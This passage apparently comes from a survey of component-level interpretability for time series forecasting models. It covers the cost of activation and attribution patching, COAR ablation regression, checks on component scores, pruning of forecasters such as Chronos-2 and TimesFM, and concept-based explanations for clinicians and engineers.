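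Liu and Xie's results also show that more accurate reconstruction doesn't always come with clearer labels. On ETTh2, the autoencoder with the largest reconstruction error had the features that best tracked known properties of the series. Their average correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.57 for the autoencoder with the smallest error.

Chronos needs the same control as the language models. A network with random weights still receives higher tokens after an upward level shift, so some of its features would probably correlate with the shift. A researcher could train an autoencoder on a randomly initialised Chronos and label its features using the same artificial series. If about a thousand features again got the label for an upward shift, the label would describe the input rather than anything Chronos had learned.

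## Cost, checks and practical use

Repeating an analysis on a network with random weights roughly doubles the computation, and many component-level methods already need a lot of it. Ablation and activation patching need a new run of the network for every component they test, so an engineer who wants to explain a working forecasting model first has to work out how many runs the analysis will take.

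### Counting the runs

The vowel classifier that Kalnāre and colleagues studied has 3 layers, 8 heads per layer and 25 time steps. For one pair of recordings, patching whole layers takes 3 runs, patching single heads takes 24, and patching every head at every time step takes 3 × 8 × 25 = 600. All three together take 627 patched runs, plus an ordinary run on each recording.

TimesFM 2.5 has 20 layers with 16 heads each. If the history fills 64 tokens, patching every head at every token takes 20 × 16 × 64 = 20,480 runs per pair. Luc and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds for one forecast by Chronos-2 on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, patching the classifier would take 12 seconds per pair. Patching TimesFM 2.5 would take about 6.5 minutes per pair, or 11 hours for 100 pairs. Running several patches as a batch would shorten these times.

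Exact patching of heads is therefore practical for many time series networks. The amount of computation becomes a problem for combinations of heads, since the 320 heads of TimesFM 2.5 form 51,040 pairs, and for smaller components such as neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions in a language model with 70 billion parameters and a 1,024-token input.

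### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. Let F be the output of interest, such as the forecast for 18:00, and let a component's activation be a on the first input and a′ on the second. The estimated effect of copying a′ into the first run is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

Attribution patching needs one run on each input to get a and a′ for all components, and one backward pass to get all the gradients, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. In *Query Circuits* (2025), finding a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Large took about 5 hours with exact patching of the connections between components and less than 10 seconds with attribution patching.

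F has to be a single number, so explaining each of 24 forecast hours separately takes 24 backward passes. For Chronos, F would have to be something like the probability of one bin, because random sampling has no ordinary gradient.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line. If the later layers compute a² and the patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

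Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which the estimate can miss an important component almost entirely. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two past tokens and gives 99.9% of the weight to last week's peak. Patching its query swaps the two weights, so the weight on the peak falls by 0.998. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.014, because the softmax curve is almost flat at 99.9%. To correct this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that.

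The other problem is cancellation. A component might raise the forecast by 10 megawatts directly and lower it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1 megawatt. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 megawatts, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass, each time setting a different layer's gradient to zero.

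Estimates can also be inaccurate overall. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated and exact effects in a language model shared only 27% of their variance, and that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the output. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of F,

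effect ≈ δ · ∂F/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

In the a² example, the new term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct 8. The ratio of this term to the first estimate also helps show whether the first estimate is reliable. A ratio near 0 suggests that it is, while a ratio of 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the saturated head, the ratio is about 7, which clearly marks the first estimate as unreliable, but the corrected estimate is still only −0.11. Splitting the patch into several small steps is more accurate but takes more computation.

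An engineer can also spend the time on exact runs. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the components with the largest estimates exactly, then patching random groups of the others to check whether the estimates missed anything important. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses exact runs to improve the remaining estimates. On a single input, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction, so the method measures a small sample exactly and shifts all other estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Corrections learned from earlier inputs were less dependable, cutting the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on one task but raising it by 52% for one model on another.

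All these results come from language models. Before relying on attribution patching for a forecaster, an engineer should compare estimated and exact effects on a sample of the forecaster's own heads.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing one component at a time. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate what happens when many components are missing at once. Their method, COAR, switches off a random set of components, records the output for one input, and repeats this thousands of times. If mᵢ is 1 when component i is on and 0 when it is off, a linear regression then fits

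output ≈ b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ

The weight wᵢ is roughly the average effect of component i over many combinations of the others. For the output min(1, a + b), with a and b both equal to 1 and each switched off half the time, the regression gives b = 0.25 and two weights of 0.5:

| Parts switched on | True output | Output from the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

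Ablating one part at a time would give both parts a score of 0, so COAR detects a contribution that single ablations miss. The output (a + b)/2 would also give weights of 0.5, but the linear model would fit that output exactly. The errors on new ablations therefore show whether components interact, but not which ones.

The weights also depend on how often the experimenter removes each part. If each part is removed only 10% of the time, both weights fall to 0.1, because the other part is nearly always there to replace it.

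Shah and colleagues tested COAR on an image classifier with 22,720 filters, using 100,000 ablations, each of a random 5% of the filters. Its predictions for new ablations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of removing single filters. A correlation of 0.65 still corresponds to only about 42% of the variance.

Shah and colleagues used between 2 and 22 ablations per component across their three image classifiers. At the same ratios, the heads of TimesFM 2.5 would require roughly 800 to 7,000 runs, far fewer than testing every pair of heads would require. Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to language models, but not to time series.

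Both estimates require access to the network's internals. COAR has to switch components off, and attribution patching needs activations and gradients. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka therefore classify mechanistic methods as model-specific. A customer who can only send series to a company's forecasting service and get forecasts back can't use either method, but can still change the input and compare the forecasts.

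### A short checking procedure

Exact or estimated, a component's score can still be misleading. An engineer can check it in four ways:

1. Repeat the measurement on randomly chosen components of the same type. For autoencoder features, also measure the effect of reconstruction alone.
2. Use inputs from different periods and, if possible, different datasets.
3. Use more than one intervention, such as mean ablation and patching in both directions.
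4. Try the method on a network whose algorithm is already known.

A large set of test inputs can still lack variety. In their patching experiments, Kim and Kim used the first 100 test windows of each dataset and three trained copies of each model, giving 300 comparisons per component. But each window starts one step after the previous one. With 336 steps of history per window, the 100 windows together cover only 435 steps, or about 18 days of hourly data. The comparisons overlap heavily and can't show whether a component matters more in another season.

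The choice of intervention can change the size of the proposed circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit numerical data. Scoring components by their direct contribution to the output produced larger circuits than patching did, and the cut-off for including a component was arbitrary.

Where the patch is applied also affects the scores. Kim and Kim copied the output of attention or the FFN before the network added it to the residual stream. If they had copied the stream after each addition, the two components would have had identical scores. Nagabhushan copied the whole stream and similarly got almost equal scores at nearly every layer.

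For the fourth check, researchers can use language models with known circuits. Zhang and Wang used two such circuits, one for choosing the right name in a sentence and one for comparing numbers, and their correction recovered more of the known heads. There seems to be no established equivalent for time series networks. In tests with artificial series, such as those of Yang and colleagues, researchers know how the data were generated but not how the network should process them.

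However, an engineer could easily build a simple test network by setting the weights of three heads by hand, so that one copies the value from 24 hours earlier, one adds a constant and one does nothing. A method that explains why the forecast changes from day to day should give all the credit to the first head. Mean ablation would pass this test, but zero ablation would also credit the head that adds a constant.

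### Pruning forecasters

So far, the main practical use of component scores in forecasting is pruning, or permanently removing parts of a network. Removing attention heads by stable rank was one example. In *Less is More*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) prune a foundation model before fine-tuning it for a particular dataset. They found that many components were nearly inactive on a given dataset. For example, half the heads in the larger of two Time-MoE models typically changed the residual stream by less than 1%.

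They remove channels, the single inputs and outputs of the network's linear layers. If m is 1 when a channel is on and g = ∂L/∂m is the gradient of the forecast loss L, then

importance ≈ |−average(g) + ½ average(g²)|

This scoring method is close to attribution patching, with zero as the replacement value and an approximate curvature term. The pruning procedure removes the least important channels in small steps, recalculating the scores each time, and then fine-tunes what is left.

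Pruning before fine-tuning gave better forecasts than fine-tuning alone in 83% of the comparisons. The average reduction in error ranged from 1.0% to 4.4% across seven models, which is modest given that the results come from a single random seed. The speedup varied much more, from none for the smaller Time-MoE to 7.4 times for the larger Moirai.

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SPAT*, remove whole attention blocks from PatchTST and iTransformer. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and keep the blocks where these products are most unevenly spread. Luc and colleagues removed one of the 12 blocks of Chronos-2 to save energy. The table compares the results:

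| Study | Model | Part removed | Reduction in size or computation | Change in accuracy | Fine-tuned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Larger Moirai | Least important channels | Run time from 1.86 to 0.25 seconds | Error 1.3% lower | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | PatchTST | One attention block | 2% fewer parameters, 14% fewer operations | MSE 1.3% lower | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | iTransformer | Most or all attention blocks | 54% fewer parameters, 57% fewer operations | MSE 4.4% lower | Yes |
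| Luc and colleagues | Chronos-2 | One complete block | 8% fewer parameters, 8% fewer operations, 6% less run time | MASE skill score from 23.0% to 21.9% | No |

When Guo and colleagues removed all three attention blocks from iTransformer, its MSE fell by 4.2% on weather data and 2.4% on electricity data. Without attention, the model forecasts each variable from its own past alone. The extra training after pruning may explain some of the improvement, but the model evidently doesn't need attention on these datasets. When they removed all attention from PatchTST, its average error rose by only about 0.5%.

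The Chronos-2 result shows why pruning needs testing on new data. Removing the block slightly improved the skill score on the six tasks that Luc and colleagues used to choose it. On all 25 tasks, the score fell by 1.1 points, and the pruned model had the better MASE on only 40% of them. The skill score for weighted quantile loss rose by 0.3 points.

The pruned model also cut carbon emissions by 9%, but the absolute saving is tiny. Luc and colleagues measured about 0.00006 grams of CO₂ per forecast on France's low-emission grid. At that rate, one forecast a day for each of 1,000 machines would emit 1.9 grams a month, and pruning would save less than 0.2 grams of that. The saving matters only for a service that makes far more forecasts.

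Engineers can prune a component without knowing what it did, because pruning succeeds if the error stays low, and they can measure the error. Fine-tuning lets the remaining components take over whatever the removed one contributed, and Qiu and colleagues found that even randomly chosen layers could work nearly as well as selected ones. Understanding what a component does would help to predict when pruning will fail. For example, if a removed head recognised public holidays, a test set without holidays would show no increase in error, and the engineer would discover the problem only at the next holiday.

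### Explanations for clinicians and engineers

Even if a component passes all the checks, its position in the network may mean nothing to the person who uses the forecast. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*. They write that a clinician may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to the "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heartbeat. Likewise, an engineer responsible for a machine thinks about overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. Learning that a failure warning depends on head 6 does not help this engineer decide whether to cool the machine or replace a part.

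De Felice and colleagues distinguish between not knowing how a network computes its output and not being able to express the computation in meaningful concepts. Component-level methods address the first problem. They may find a component that matches a concept, but nothing in the network's training ensures that such a component exists. The proposed alternative extends the concept bottleneck over time, with a combined loss:

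loss = α × forecast error + β × current concept error + γ × future concept error

The last term is there because a variable that matches thermal stress today may drift away from it as the model steps forward in time. The design requires labelled concept values, which are expensive to obtain, though De Felice and colleagues expect language models and automatic concept discovery to reduce the cost.

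A head number is a poor explanation for a clinician, but the people who maintain a model also need explanations, and they can use the number to find the part to test, retrain or remove. In an example from image recognition, Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes, so adding the square to other images caused errors. They used COAR to find 25 filters responsible, about 1% of the total, without needing to name any of them. Removing these filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on normal images by no more than 1 percentage point.

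De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that concept-based models are prone to leakage. These models therefore also need component tests, such as the one in which van Sprang and colleagues replaced the clock slice.

De Felice and colleagues also argue that explanations added after training can't guarantee that the network uses the patterns they describe, partly because the explanation is a different model from the one that makes the prediction. They accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, reveal spurious correlations and help to discover concepts. The concern about a different model applies to a simplified copy of the network and to COAR's linear model, but less to ablation and patching, which run the network itself. The theorem they cite, by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns scores for inputs and doesn't cover interventions on components.

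There is little evidence on whether component-level explanations help people who use time series models. In the closest study, by Yeo and colleagues, four clinicians rated feature labels as plausible, but plausible labels may not improve decisions. A more useful experiment would give engineers a mix of sound and faulty forecasts, give half of them explanations in their own terms, and compare how many faulty forecasts each group caught.
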